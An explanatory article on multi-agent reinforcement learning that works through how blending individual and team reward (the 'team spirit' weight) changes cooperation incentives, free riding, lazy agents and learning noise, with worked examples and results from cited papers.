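# Blending individual and team reward in multi-agent training, and the behavior it selects

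## Individual, team and blended reward

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several computer programs learn at the same time in a shared environment, each adjusting its behavior to raise a number called its reward. The designer of the training decides whether that number reflects the program's own results, its whole team's results, or a weighted mixture of the two. Changing only the weight in the mixture can determine whether teammates help or ignore each other.

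Most of the vocabulary comes from the case of a single learner. An agent is the program that chooses actions, and the environment is whatever it acts on, which returns a new observation after each action. A policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into its next action. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the goal as a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. The agent learns by trial and error, as the training algorithm makes an action more likely if more reward than usual followed it, and less likely if less did. The agent can learn this way without understanding the task, as long as the reward changes when its behavior does.

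Suppose two agents are gathering apples in a field, and each apple is worth 1. Agent 1 works an open patch, while agent 2's patch is behind a gate that swings shut unless held. If agent 1 gathers for the whole episode (one full run of the game), it picks 4 apples and agent 2 picks 2. If agent 1 stops to hold the gate, it picks only 1 and agent 2 picks 8. Helping therefore leaves agent 1 with three fewer apples and agent 2 with six more.

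The standard model for more than one learner is a Markov game. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the state of the world changes in response to all the players' actions together, and each player then receives its own reward, which can depend on what everybody did. The simplest way to train in such a game is independent learning, in which each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment. For example, agent 2 treats a gate that agent 1 opens as part of its environment, but that environment changes as agent 1 learns.

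In games with opponents, the opponents often come from self-play, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines as interaction with copies or past versions of oneself. The opponents then improve along with the learner. Willis and colleagues also use "self-play" for several agents that share one set of network parameters. This is a different arrangement, because teammates can share parameters without playing against copies of themselves.

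### From individual to blended reward

An agent's individual reward, written ρ_i for agent i, is what it earns from its own actions and outcomes before any sharing. In the field example, agent 1 earns 4 and agent 2 earns 2 if agent 1 keeps gathering. If agent 1 holds the gate, they earn 1 and 8. "Individual" refers to who collects the reward, even if another agent helped produce it. Six of agent 2's eight apples depend on agent 1 holding the gate. Training on individual reward alone gives agent 1 no reason to hold the gate, because it earns more by gathering.

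A team reward is a single number that every member receives. It is usually the mean of the individual rewards, which is 3 without help and 4.5 with it, so holding the gate now gives the higher reward. The sum would rank the two actions the same way on a different scale. Some tasks supply only a team reward. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) studies this case and gives the example of a two-player soccer team whose reward is the number of goals. A designer who wanted to blend rewards in that game would first have to invent an individual reward.

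Where separate scores do exist, a designer can mix them with the team mean:

r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τ·mean(ρ)

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) calls the weight τ "team spirit" in its account of training OpenAI Five, a system that played a five-against-five video game. At τ = 0 each agent receives only its individual reward, and at τ = 1 all agents receive the same team reward.

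It is easy to misread τ as the share of an agent's reward that depends on other agents. The team mean includes the agent's own reward, so some of what the formula takes away with one hand it gives back with the other. For a team of N agents, collecting terms gives

r_i = (1 − τ + τ/N)ρ_i + (τ/N)·(sum of the teammates' individual rewards)

The agent's own result therefore has weight 1 − τ + τ/N, and each teammate's result has weight τ/N. In a team of two, τ = 0.5 leaves three quarters of the weight on the agent's own result. Even at τ = 1, that result has weight 1/N. The N weights add up to 1, and the sum of r_i over the team equals the original total, so blending only redistributes reward.

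### The same mixture in other notations

Work on social dilemmas (situations in which each agent can gain by acting selfishly, but all do worse if all do so) tends to start from the other end, with what an agent keeps. Willis and colleagues write s, for self-interest, for the proportion of its own reward that an agent retains, and divide the remaining 1 − s equally among the other N − 1 agents. Agent i then receives

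s·ρ_i + (1 − s)/(N − 1)·(sum of the teammates' individual rewards)

Matching this with the previous formula gives s = 1 − τ(N − 1)/N, or equivalently τ = (1 − s)N/(N − 1). As τ rises from 0 to 1, s falls from 1 to 1/N. No τ in this range gives s = 0, at which an agent would count its teammates' results and ignore its own. The same paper defines the self-interest level as the largest s at which every agent in a dilemma still does better by cooperating.

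Team size enters the conversion, so a value of τ means little until one knows N. Here is what τ = 0.5 amounts to in three teams:

| Agents in the team | Weight on own reward (s) | Weight on each teammate | Own weight ÷ one teammate's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.005 | 101 |

As the team grows, the combined weight on others rises toward one half, while the weight on each teammate shrinks toward zero. In the team of a hundred, an agent's blended reward rises if it gives up one apple to bring two to every teammate, but falls if it gives up one to bring fifty to a single teammate.

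The most general notation is the reward transformation matrix T from *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020). Row i lists the weights that agent i's final reward puts on each agent's individual reward, including its own, and each row sums to 1. The identity matrix gives the original selfish game. The blend is the special case with s on the diagonal and τ/N everywhere else. Baker calls a team "hard" when its members share reward completely and "soft" when they share but may weight themselves and their teammates unequally.

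To see that the notations agree, suppose agent 1 holds the gate, so the individual rewards are 1 and 8, and τ = 0.8.

- With team spirit, the team mean is 4.5 and agent 1 receives 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 3.8.
- With self-interest, s = 1 − 0.8/2 = 0.6, and agent 1 receives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 8 = 3.8.
- With the matrix, agent 1's row is (0.6, 0.4), which applied to (1, 8) gives 3.8. Agent 2's row is (0.4, 0.6), which gives 5.2.

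The two final rewards add up to 9, the number of apples picked.

A matrix can also describe asymmetric arrangements that τ and s cannot. Suppose agent 1's row is (0.5, 0.5) and agent 2's is (0, 1), so agent 1's reward depends on both harvests and agent 2's only on its own. With the gate held, agent 1 receives 4.5 and agent 2 receives 8, which makes 12.5 out of nine apples. This is harmless in a simulation, where reward is only a training signal and the designer can hand out as much as the training needs, but it would not work as a contract between parties who have to pay each other. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, want contracts of that kind, so they make transfers zero-sum, with one agent giving up whatever another gains. In Baker's layout this would require every column to sum to 1. The difference rarely comes up because in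 the plain blend both the rows and the columns sum to 1.

### Two effects of changing τ

Changing τ changes which action gives an agent more reward. At τ = 0.5, agent 1 receives 3.5 for gathering and 2.75 for holding the gate. At τ = 0.8, it receives 3.2 for gathering and 3.8 for holding the gate. The two rewards are equal at τ = 2/3. This effect on incentives would remain even if the agents could compute every payoff exactly.

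Changing τ also changes how clearly an agent's reward reflects its own actions. Suppose agent 1 finds a shorter path and picks one extra apple. At τ = 0, its reward rises by 1. At τ = 1, its reward rises by only 0.5 and also includes half of agent 2's reward for that episode. If luck moves agent 2's harvest up or down by three apples, agent 1's reward swings by 1.5, which makes the 0.5 gain hard to detect. More teammates make the problem worse. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) found that individual reward outperformed shared reward, and attributes the gap to the difficulty of telling, as agents are added, whether any one of them is contributing to the common goal.

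Either effect can occur without the other. If agent 1 had no gate to hold and could affect only its own harvest, more apples would be better for it at every τ, since the weight on its own reward never falls to zero. Raising τ would then blur its signal without changing its incentives. If the game had no randomness and the teammate's behavior stayed fixed, raising τ would still change the incentives but would not blur the signal. Most training runs contain both effects, so when behavior changes after a change in τ, you can't tell from that change alone which effect was responsible.

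### Free riding and lazy agents

An agent that does little for its team may be free riding or lazy, and its behavior can look the same in both cases.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes a free rider problem as one in which each group member's incentive not to contribute jeopardizes the group's efficient production of something. The entry classes this as a problem of conflicting interests, distinct from coordination problems, in which the obstacle is a lack of information.

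The classic treatment for teams is by Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. Team members divide what they jointly produce, nobody can observe anybody else's effort, and each bears the cost of their own. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof that no rule for dividing up the whole output makes the efficient level of effort an equilibrium, that is, a situation in which no member gains by changing their own effort alone. The core of it is short. At the efficient level, a little more effort produces just what it costs. A worker will go that far only if they receive everything the last bit of effort produces, and several people cannot each receive all of it. (This quick version covers only smooth sharing rules. Border gives a longer argument for the rest.)

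Whether the result carries over to a blended reward depends on whether the designer subtracts the energy used before or after sharing. Suppose agent 1 can pick one extra apple by working harder, which uses energy worth 0.7 of an apple. If the designer subtracts the 0.7 from the individual reward before sharing, the net gain is 0.3. At τ = 1, agent 1 receives 0.15, so it does better by working harder. If the designer subtracts the 0.7 after sharing, agent 1 receives half an apple at τ = 1 but loses the full 0.7, so it does better by slacking. In this second case, agent 1 benefits from working harder only when τ is below 0.6. An agent benefits from holding the gate, if that takes no extra energy, only when τ is above 2/3, so no single value of τ encourages both behaviors.

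When the team reward covers all the costs and τ = 1, every agent receives the same reward, so no agent can gain at the team's expense and free riding in the strict sense cannot occur. Agents in such teams can still become idle, a problem that Sunehag and colleagues named the "lazy agent". They saw it when a single central learner controlled two agents. Once one agent had learned something useful, the other's exploration interfered with it and lowered the team reward, so training discouraged the second agent from exploring. In their soccer example, the weaker scorer's shots have worse results on average, so that player learns to stop shooting and presumably never gets the practice it needs to improve. Later writers use the term more broadly. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) attributes such complacency to agents being unable to determine their own contribution to a joint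 reward.

If training could supply the exact expected reward of every policy an agent might learn, a lazy agent would improve, because its own reward is higher when it contributes, but a free rider would not change. The two problems therefore need different remedies. Raising τ can remove free riding when the costs are inside the shared reward, but it makes laziness more likely because it makes the signal even less clear.

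Recent papers often confuse free-riding with laziness. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of training methods for teams of language models, classifies silent or near-silent agents that receive equal credit as "free-riding". Those agents are lazy unless speaking would bring them a penalty that their teammates don't share. *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (2020) makes the opposite mistake. It describes "lazy" agents as having no desire to optimize their policies, which treats a weak learning signal as a motive. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) calls lazy agents a persistent challenge in both older systems and language-model teams.

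Credit assignment is not always a problem under team reward, though. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites results on StarCraft benchmarks in which agents that shared parameters and learned independently from the team reward alone matched methods designed to work out each agent's contribution.

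## How much sharing makes cooperation pay

Assume for now that every agent knows all the payoffs and picks the action with the highest blended reward, so τ affects behavior only through incentives. We can then calculate the value of τ at which their behavior switches.

Suppose an act costs an agent c and gives one teammate b. With the weights given earlier for a team of N, the act raises the agent's blended reward when

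b/c > (1 − τ + τ/N)/(τ/N) = 1 + N(1 − τ)/τ

For holding the gate, b/c is 2 and N is 2, which gives τ = 2/3 as before. For a team of five, the thresholds are:

| Team spirit (τ) | Helping pays when b/c exceeds | Weight on a teammate ÷ weight on self |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12.7 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 2.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.97 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a τ of 0.5, an agent will not give up one point to bring a teammate five. The required ratio falls mostly at low values of τ. Raising τ from 0.3 to 0.5 halves the ratio, while raising it from 0.97 to 1 barely changes it. If an act helps several teammates at once, b is their combined gain, because the blend weights their rewards equally.

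Biologists know the same condition as Hamilton's rule, under which natural selection can favor helping a relative when c < hb, where h measures how closely the two are related. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, built a reward on this idea. Each agent carries a string of artificial genes, and its reward is its own payoff plus every other agent's payoff times the fraction of genes the two share. The blended reward takes the same form when divided by the agent's weight on its own payoff, and h is then the value in the last column of the table. With five agents and τ = 0.83, h is about one half, the same as for full siblings.

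Rosseau and colleagues also checked whether simple learners find the threshold. They created 64 agents, one for each possible string of six two-valued genes, and had them play a cooperation game against each other. Each agent could recognize its opponents but could not see their genes. The agents learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity exceeded c/b, as the rule predicts, and without the shared reward they all learned to defect.

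### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Baker's version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate (the reward, R) and 0 if both defect (the punishment, P). If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −2 (the "sucker's payoff", S) and the defector gets 4 (the temptation, T). Baker distinguishes two motives for defecting, greed (T > R) and fear (P > S), and this game has both.

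With self-interest s, each agent's reward is s times its own payoff plus 1 − s times the other's:

| | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Other cooperates | 2s + 2(1 − s) = 2 | 4s − 2(1 − s) = 6s − 2 |
| Other defects | −2s + 4(1 − s) = 4 − 6s | 0 |

If the other agent cooperates, cooperating is better when 2 > 6s − 2, which simplifies to s < 2/3. If the other agent defects, cooperating is better when 4 − 6s > 0, which gives the same condition. Cooperation is therefore dominant (better whatever the other agent does) when s < 2/3. For two players, s = 1 − τ/2, so the condition becomes τ > 2/3.

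Greed and fear disappear at the same point here because cooperating always costs 2 and gives the other player 4. In other games, one can be present without the other. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) analyze a stag hunt in which both players get 4 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone cooperator gets 0 and a lone defector 3. There is no greed in this game, since cooperating with a cooperator brings 4 and defecting brings only 3, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even without sharing. Fear remains, because cooperating with a defector brings 0 and defecting brings 1. With sharing, cooperating with a defector brings 3(1 − s), which exceeds 1 only when s < 2/3.

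### The public goods game

In a public goods game, each of n players has one unit of money and can put any part of it into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by k, a number between 1 and n, and divides the result equally among all the players, whether or not they contributed. Each unit contributed returns k units to the group but only k/n to the player who put it in, so a selfish player contributes nothing.

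Sharing does nothing to the benefit side of this decision. Every player receives the same k/n from the extra unit, and an average of equal amounts is the same amount, whatever the weights. The cost falls only on the contributor, and its weight in the contributor's blended reward is s. Contributing therefore pays when

s < k/n, or equivalently τ > (n − k)/(n − 1)

With k = 2, cooperation requires s below 0.5 in a group of four, 0.2 in a group of ten, and 0.02 in a group of a hundred. This means τ must be above 0.67, 0.89 and 0.99, respectively. A larger group needs more sharing because each member receives a smaller part of the doubled unit, so the contributor's weight on the cost must also be smaller.

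Cooperation can also increase in stages. In an example from Willis and colleagues' paper on Markov games, the game multiplies contributions by k₁ up to a certain amount and by a smaller k₂ beyond it. Players contribute up to that amount when s lies between k₂/n and k₁/n, and contribute everything only when s is below k₂/n. For ten players with k₁ = 5 and k₂ = 2, a moderate blend with s = 0.3 would bring only partial cooperation.

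### Selfishness level and self-interest level

Such a threshold can measure how hard a game is. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) add α times the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff. They define the selfishness level as the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest possible total becomes an equilibrium.

If only one outcome has the highest total, the selfishness level is the largest ratio of a player's gain from deviating alone from that outcome to the group's resulting loss. In Baker's prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 2 and lowers the total from 4 to 2, so the level is 1. Adding a share α of the total to each player's reward gives the same incentives as the blend with τ = αn/(1 + αn), so α = 1 for two players again gives τ = 2/3.

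The self-interest level, s*, from Willis and colleagues requires cooperation to be dominant, whereas Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level only requires it to be an equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the selfishness level is 0 because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, but s* is 2/3. The scales also run in opposite directions, so a harder game has a higher selfishness level but a lower s*.

For n players, s* always lies between 1/n and 1. The lower bound holds because Willis and colleagues define a social dilemma as a game in which each agent's cooperation raises the group's total reward whatever the others do. At s = 1/n, every agent receives the group's mean reward, so cooperating raises an agent's own reward too. Full sharing therefore always resolves such a dilemma, and the open question is how much less sharing would be enough.

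Both measures so far treat all teammates alike. Willis and colleagues call s* the *symmetrical* self-interest level, and add a *general* level, g*, for cases where each agent can share different amounts with different teammates. For each sharing arrangement that makes cooperation dominant, they find the smallest share of its own reward that any agent keeps, and g* is the largest of these values. It can never be lower than s*, because equal sharing is one of the arrangements considered.

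### Group size and the form of the interaction

Larger groups do not always need more sharing. In Baker's game, cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 2 and gives its teammate 4. With more players, a cooperator could give 4 to a single teammate or 4 to each teammate.

| Players | 4 to one teammate | 4 to every teammate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | s < 0.67, τ > 0.67 | s < 0.67, τ > 0.67 |
| 5 | s < 0.33, τ > 0.83 | s < 0.67, τ > 0.42 |
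| 100 | s < 0.02, τ > 0.99 | s < 0.67, τ > 0.34 |

If an agent's help reaches only one teammate, the weight its reward gives that teammate shrinks as the team grows, so agents in large teams have to share almost all their reward before helping is worthwhile. If the help reaches every teammate, the total benefit grows as fast as the weight on each one shrinks, so larger teams don't need to share more.

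Apt and Schäfer study the second version and find a selfishness level of c/(b(n − 1) − c), which falls toward zero as n grows. They conclude that the dilemma becomes less acute in larger groups, but measured by s, its difficulty doesn't change with group size. The two scales describe the same switch in behavior and differ only in what they hold fixed, so a claim that cooperation is easier or harder in large groups means little unless it specifies the scale.

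Unlike the symmetrical level, the general level depends on who benefits from each player's cooperation. Willis and colleagues compare two three-player games in which a player gains 1 by defecting. In the first, cooperating gives 1.5 to each of the other two players. In the second, the players stand in a circle and cooperating gives 3 to the next player only. The symmetrical level is 3/5 in both games, because only the total benefit matters when players share equally. The general level is 3/5 in the first game but 3/4 in the second, where each player can keep three quarters of its reward and give the rest to the player whose cooperation benefits it.

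The gap widens as groups grow. In the circle, g* stays at 3/4 however many players join. If everyone affects everyone equally, and the total benefit of cooperating stays at 3, g* falls toward zero. Willis and colleagues also consider a circle in which everyone affects everyone but the effect halves with each step of distance. There g* levels off at 3/7, because players need to share only with their immediate neighbors. In a fourth arrangement, the other players deal only with one "tycoon", who must give each of them a reason to cooperate. The tycoon's reward must be divided among the whole group, so g* again falls toward zero. A single τ cannot make use of any of these patterns. When teammates affect each other unevenly, it puts much of its weight on agents who make no difference.

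### When only full sharing gives the optimum

Some games have an infinite selfishness level, which means no τ below 1 makes the best outcome an equilibrium. Apt and Schäfer prove this for a tragedy of the commons in which each player chooses a fraction of a shared resource to use, and the value of every unit falls as total use rises. A player who uses x when total use is t gets x(1 − t). The group's total payoff, t(1 − t), is highest at t = 1/2.

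The total is almost flat at the top of that curve. Suppose two players each use 0.25, and one moves to 0.26. That player gains 0.0024 while the group loses 0.0001, a ratio of 24 to 1. If the player moves to 0.251 instead, the ratio is 249 to 1. Smaller deviations give larger ratios, so no finite α outweighs every such ratio.

The level is infinite because its definition requires the exact optimum, but players can get close to it with a finite level. With blended rewards, the equilibrium of this game has total use ns/(ns + 1). Two selfish players (τ = 0) use 2/3 of the resource and get 89% of the best possible total, and at τ = 0.8 they get 99%. Larger groups need much more sharing to get close. A hundred players get 4% of the best total at τ = 0, 18% at τ = 0.8, and 89% only at τ = 0.99.

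### Bad equilibria that sharing leaves in place

Making a good outcome an equilibrium does not remove bad equilibria. Apt and Schäfer give the example of two players who each get 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise. If both choose B, neither can gain by switching alone at any level of sharing.

More sharing can even keep a team from reaching a better outcome. Suppose five agents evenly split the cost of an old server at 10 a day, so each pays 2. A new server would cost only 1 a day, also split among its users. A selfish agent switches because it would pay 1 instead of 2, and the others follow. But the first agent to leave adds 1 to the team's total bill, since the old server still costs 10. At τ = 1, switching would raise that agent's blended cost from 2 to 2.2, so it stays. For any τ above 5/6, all five agents can stay on the old server at ten times the necessary cost.

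Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, prove that in cost-sharing games, the worst equilibrium can become arbitrarily costly compared with the optimum as altruism approaches its maximum. They also study congestion games, where a route gets slower as more players use it. When delays grow linearly with use, the worst equilibrium can cost up to 2.5 times the optimum with selfish players and up to 3 times with fully altruistic ones. Their upper bound for the *best* equilibrium improves over the same range, from twice the optimum to the optimum itself. Altruism can make the worst equilibrium worse because one player's move can hurt many others. A player whose reward includes those losses gains from fewer moves, so more arrangements are stable, including poor ones. However, Chen and colleagues describe simple scheduling games in which the worst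 pure equilibrium improves with altruism.

These traps are a good reason to use the stricter test of dominance, which leaves only one outcome for rational agents. Equal sharing cannot always pass that test. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game in which the total reward is highest when exactly two players cooperate. At s = 3/5, all three ways of choosing the two cooperators are equilibria, and because the blend treats the players identically, it cannot determine which one should defect. Unequal sharing can, if the players agree in advance on who will defect.

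The thresholds also assume that everyone shares to the same degree. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) studies road networks where part of the traffic is fully altruistic and the rest is selfish. For the class of networks it covers, the worst-case harm from adding altruists is greatest when they make up exactly half of the traffic, and it vanishes as their share approaches zero or one. These are worst cases over many possible networks, so they don't predict what a typical mixed team will do, but they show that making some agents altruistic doesn't always help.

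### What the thresholds assume

Each calculation starts from a table of every payoff in the game, which doubles in length with each added player. Willis and colleagues compute g* with a linear program, a standard method for optimizing under constraints. Their solving time roughly triples with each added player and reaches 86 seconds for seventeen players. In simulated worlds where agents move around and act over thousands of steps, nobody can write down the full table, so researchers have to estimate thresholds by training agents at different values of s.

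The results also take the sum of the payoffs as the measure of what is good for the group. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, use the sum of the logarithms instead, which counts a loss more heavily when it falls on someone who has little. If an agent's own log payoff has weight 1, cooperation in a two-player dilemma becomes an equilibrium once the weight on the other's log payoff reaches

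(log T − log R)/(log R − log S)

Adding 3 to every payoff in Baker's game makes them all positive, as logarithms require, and gives T = 7, R = 5 and S = 1. The required weight is then 0.21, compared with 0.5 for ordinary payoffs. Less concern for the other player is enough because defecting cuts that player's payoff to 1, and the logarithm magnifies the loss. Adding 10 instead of 3 raises the required weight to 0.38. With ordinary sums, adding a constant doesn't change the weight, so the fairness measure introduces a new choice about where to set zero. Willis and colleagues point out that if the good of the group means the payoff of its worst-off member, the prisoner's dilemma no longer meets their definition of a social dilemma, because cooperating with a defector lowers the worst payoff from 0 to −2.

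These measures all cover only the members of the group. If an agent spends 1 to take 3 from an outsider and give it to a teammate, b/c is 3 under the rule at the start of this section, and raising τ makes the act more attractive.

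## Why a shared reward is harder to learn from

The thresholds in the previous section apply to agents that already know every payoff. A learning agent has to discover those payoffs by trial and error, and the more of its reward comes from teammates, the more trials it usually needs to improve its own work.

### How much noise teammates add

Suppose an agent tries an action that changes its own reward by δ and has no effect on its teammates. Luck also moves every agent's individual reward up and down between episodes, independently and with the same variance σ². In a team of N, the blend multiplies the agent's own reward by s and each teammate's by τ/N. The action therefore changes the blended reward by sδ, and the variance of the blended reward is

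σ²[s² + (N − 1)(τ/N)²]

The number of episodes it takes to detect a change is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the change. With individual reward, that ratio is σ²/δ². Dividing the blended ratio by the individual one gives the slowdown that sharing causes:

1 + (N − 1)h²

h is the weight on one teammate's reward divided by the weight on the agent's own reward, as in Hamilton's rule. The table gives the slowdown for a team of five. Its last column assumes that δ is one apple, that luck has a standard deviation of three apples, and that the agent compares the average rewards of two actions until they differ by two standard errors.

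| Team spirit (τ) | h | Samples relative to τ = 0 | Episodes with each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 72 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 1.025 | 74 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 1.1 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 1.8 | 129 |
| 0.97 | 0.87 | 4 | 288 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 360 |

The number of samples needed grows mostly at high values of τ. Raising τ from 0 to 0.5 adds 11%, but raising it from 0.8 to 1 nearly triples the number. The benefit-to-cost ratio at which helping becomes worthwhile falls mostly at low values of τ.

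The slowdown equals N at τ = 1, so it grows without limit as the team does. At any lower τ it is bounded. For τ = 0.8 it peaks at 1.8 in a team of six, and a team of a hundred needs only 1.15 times as many samples as under individual reward. This is because each teammate's reward has very little weight in a large team, and the independent random variation in those rewards mostly cancels out.

These figures are illustrative and depend heavily on the assumption that noise is independent and equal across agents. If the same luck hits everyone (a bad season for apples, say), the noise doesn't cancel, and full sharing among five agents multiplies the samples needed by 25 instead of 5. If the noise is independent but teammates' rewards have twice the standard deviation of the agent's own, the multiple is 17. If two agents compete for the same apples, one's good luck is the other's bad luck, and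 sharing can remove noise. The model also assumes that the learner uses the shared reward unmodified, whereas some methods try to estimate the teammates' part and subtract it.

*Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Yang and Liu, 2026) uses an approximation of the same form for fully shared reward. It approximates the variance of an agent's policy gradient (the estimated direction in which to adjust its policy) as one term for the agent's own exploration plus N − 1 times a term for the other agents' exploration. Yang and Liu measured this variance in a one-step game where agents choose among resources and share the penalty for congestion, and found that it was 8.9 with five agents and about 5,700 with 1,500.

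Noisier gradients should slow training, but this effect is hard to isolate because in most experiments changing the reward also changes the incentives. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing two reward signals. Nine agents built on the same small language model each answer a school math problem, and a router picks one answer at random to be graded. Under shared reward, every agent receives that grade, although eight times out of nine it is for another agent's answer. The alternative signal is the grade minus an estimate of what the team would have scored without the agent. On average, both signals push each agent in the same direction, so they differ only in noise.

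The less noisy signal gave better results in 24 of 30 paired comparisons. At one learning rate, four of the ten agents trained on shared reward ended clearly worse than they had started, while none of the ten trained on the less noisy signal did. In a separate experiment with three agents, reducing the noise brought no measurable benefit. The noise seems to matter in practice, but perhaps not in very small teams.

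### One number for the whole team

A shared reward can be hard to learn from even when rewards aren't random. Bagnell and Ng (2005) prove this with a simple one-step game in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*. Each of n agents chooses between two actions, one of which always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0. The learner sees only the average reward and must find a policy within 0.05 of the best possible average.

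Each trial returns one of n + 1 possible averages. After m trials there are at most (n + 1)^m different records of results, so the learner can end up with at most that many different policies. But there are 2^n ways of assigning the correct actions, and any one policy is nearly right for only a tiny fraction of them. If m is too small, some assignment defeats the learner. The number of trials must be at least

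(0.32n − 1.39)/ln(n + 1)

This bound grows almost in proportion to n. For 100,000 traffic lights and one trial a day, it is about 2,800 days. For five agents it is less than one trial, so the theorem puts no useful limit on small teams. If each agent could see its own reward, a single trial would be enough for all of them, since any agent that received 0 could then switch.

Bagnell and Ng also prove that, in longer games with randomness, a learner that sees the local rewards needs a number of trials that grows only with the logarithm of n. The proof assumes that each agent directly influences a limited number of known neighbors, and that the learner can explore in a way that visits every local situation often enough. The learner estimates how each neighborhood works and then computes a good joint policy from those estimates. The growth is only logarithmic because the chance of a bad estimate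 falls exponentially with more data, so a little extra data keeps many more estimates accurate at once.

The goal in this second result is still the average reward of the whole team. Local rewards help because they give the learner information it uses to plan for everyone, so the theorem does not justify making each agent selfish. It shows that adding up the rewards before the learner receives them discards information that would have helped the team.

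Bagnell and Ng tried the simpler approach of training agents directly on local rewards. Their agents kept a ring of computers running, where a machine was more likely to fail if its neighbor had failed. The number of samples needed grew roughly linearly with the number of agents under the global reward, but stayed about the same under local rewards, up to more than a hundred agents. However, training on local rewards is not guaranteed to reach the best cooperative policy.

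*Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio* (2026) compares training signals in a traffic simulation with 196 intersections. Agents trained on the team reward, summed over all 196, hardly improved. They finished with a team reward 36% worse than agents trained on local signals, with 2.4 times the average queue and 3.7 times the average wait. However, traffic suits local training signals because an intersection's own queue already reflects most of the effects of its actions.

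### How an agent becomes lazy

Because of noise, an agent may fail to notice what its actions are worth. In the original account of the lazy agent, Sunehag and colleagues describe a different obstacle, which is that the agent's early attempts actually hurt the team.

One of their test games, Fetch, shows how this could happen. Two agents carry items across a maze, and the team scores 3 for each pickup and 5 for each delivery. In the hardest version, a single narrow corridor connects the two sides. Under a fully shared reward, the trouble would develop like this:

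1. By chance, one agent learns the round trip first, and the team starts to earn 8 points a trip.
2. The other agent still moves almost at random. When it wanders into the corridor it blocks its partner, and the team earns less than usual.
3. Both agents receive the same reward, so training makes the second agent less likely to enter the corridor and more likely to wait in a corner.
4. The second agent now rarely reaches an item, so it never learns the trip. Its partner gets better at working alone, which makes each interruption more expensive.

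Suppose a clumsy attempt earns the second agent 1 point on average and reduces its partner's reward by 2, while a skilled attempt would earn 8 without hurting its partner. At τ = 0, the clumsy attempt brings the agent 1 point, so it keeps trying and eventually improves. At τ = 1, the same attempt lowers the team's total by 1, so it gives up. The agent stops trying once τ exceeds 2/3. More samples of clumsy attempts would not help, because the agent has correctly learned that they hurt the team. It would need to see the results of skilled attempts, but it never gets good enough to make them.

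Agents that learn independently, rather than through a central learner, also face what Sunehag and colleagues call spurious rewards. In these games an agent sees only four squares ahead and two to each side. If its partner makes a delivery out of sight, the shared 5 points reinforce whatever the agent was doing at the time, even if it was facing a wall.

Laziness also appeared in one-corridor Fetch with one of the proposed repair methods, when each agent had its own network. Agents that shared a network and had role labels learned the task perfectly. Sharing a network makes it hard for one agent to fall far behind, because each agent's experience trains both. Sharing worked less well in a game where one agent's apples were worth ten times the other's.

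### Raising team spirit in Megaverse

Petrenko, Wijmans and colleagues tested the blended reward in *Megaverse* (2021) on eight tasks in a simulated 3D world, with teams of two and four agents. Because sharing rewards makes credit assignment harder, they gradually raised τ from 0 to 1 over the first billion training steps. They compared these teams with teams that kept individual rewards.

Team spirit helped in only one task, TowerBuilding, where agents stack boxes. With individual rewards, two agents did about as well as one, and four did worse, because they competed for reward instead of working together. Team spirit improved results for both team sizes. The reward for placing a box roughly doubles with each level of height, and a tall tower needs low boxes as scaffolding. An agent that lays the scaffolding therefore earns much less than the one that places the top box, which would explain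 why sharing the reward helped.

Team spirit lowered performance in HexExplore, where agents search a maze for an object, and in Collect, where they gather green objects and avoid red ones. Agents can score well in both tasks while ignoring each other, so sharing reward had little selfishness to correct but still added noise. In the other five tasks, team spirit either had no effect or hurt performance.

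The null results are weak evidence. Even single agents made little progress on several of the eight tasks, and any benefit from changing the reward is hard to detect when agents don't get far enough to cooperate. Each result also comes from only three training runs, and the only alternative to individual reward was a schedule that ended at full sharing. A team trained at a constant τ = 0.5 might have kept most of the benefit in TowerBuilding and avoided most of the harm in Collect.

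### Smaller teams within a group

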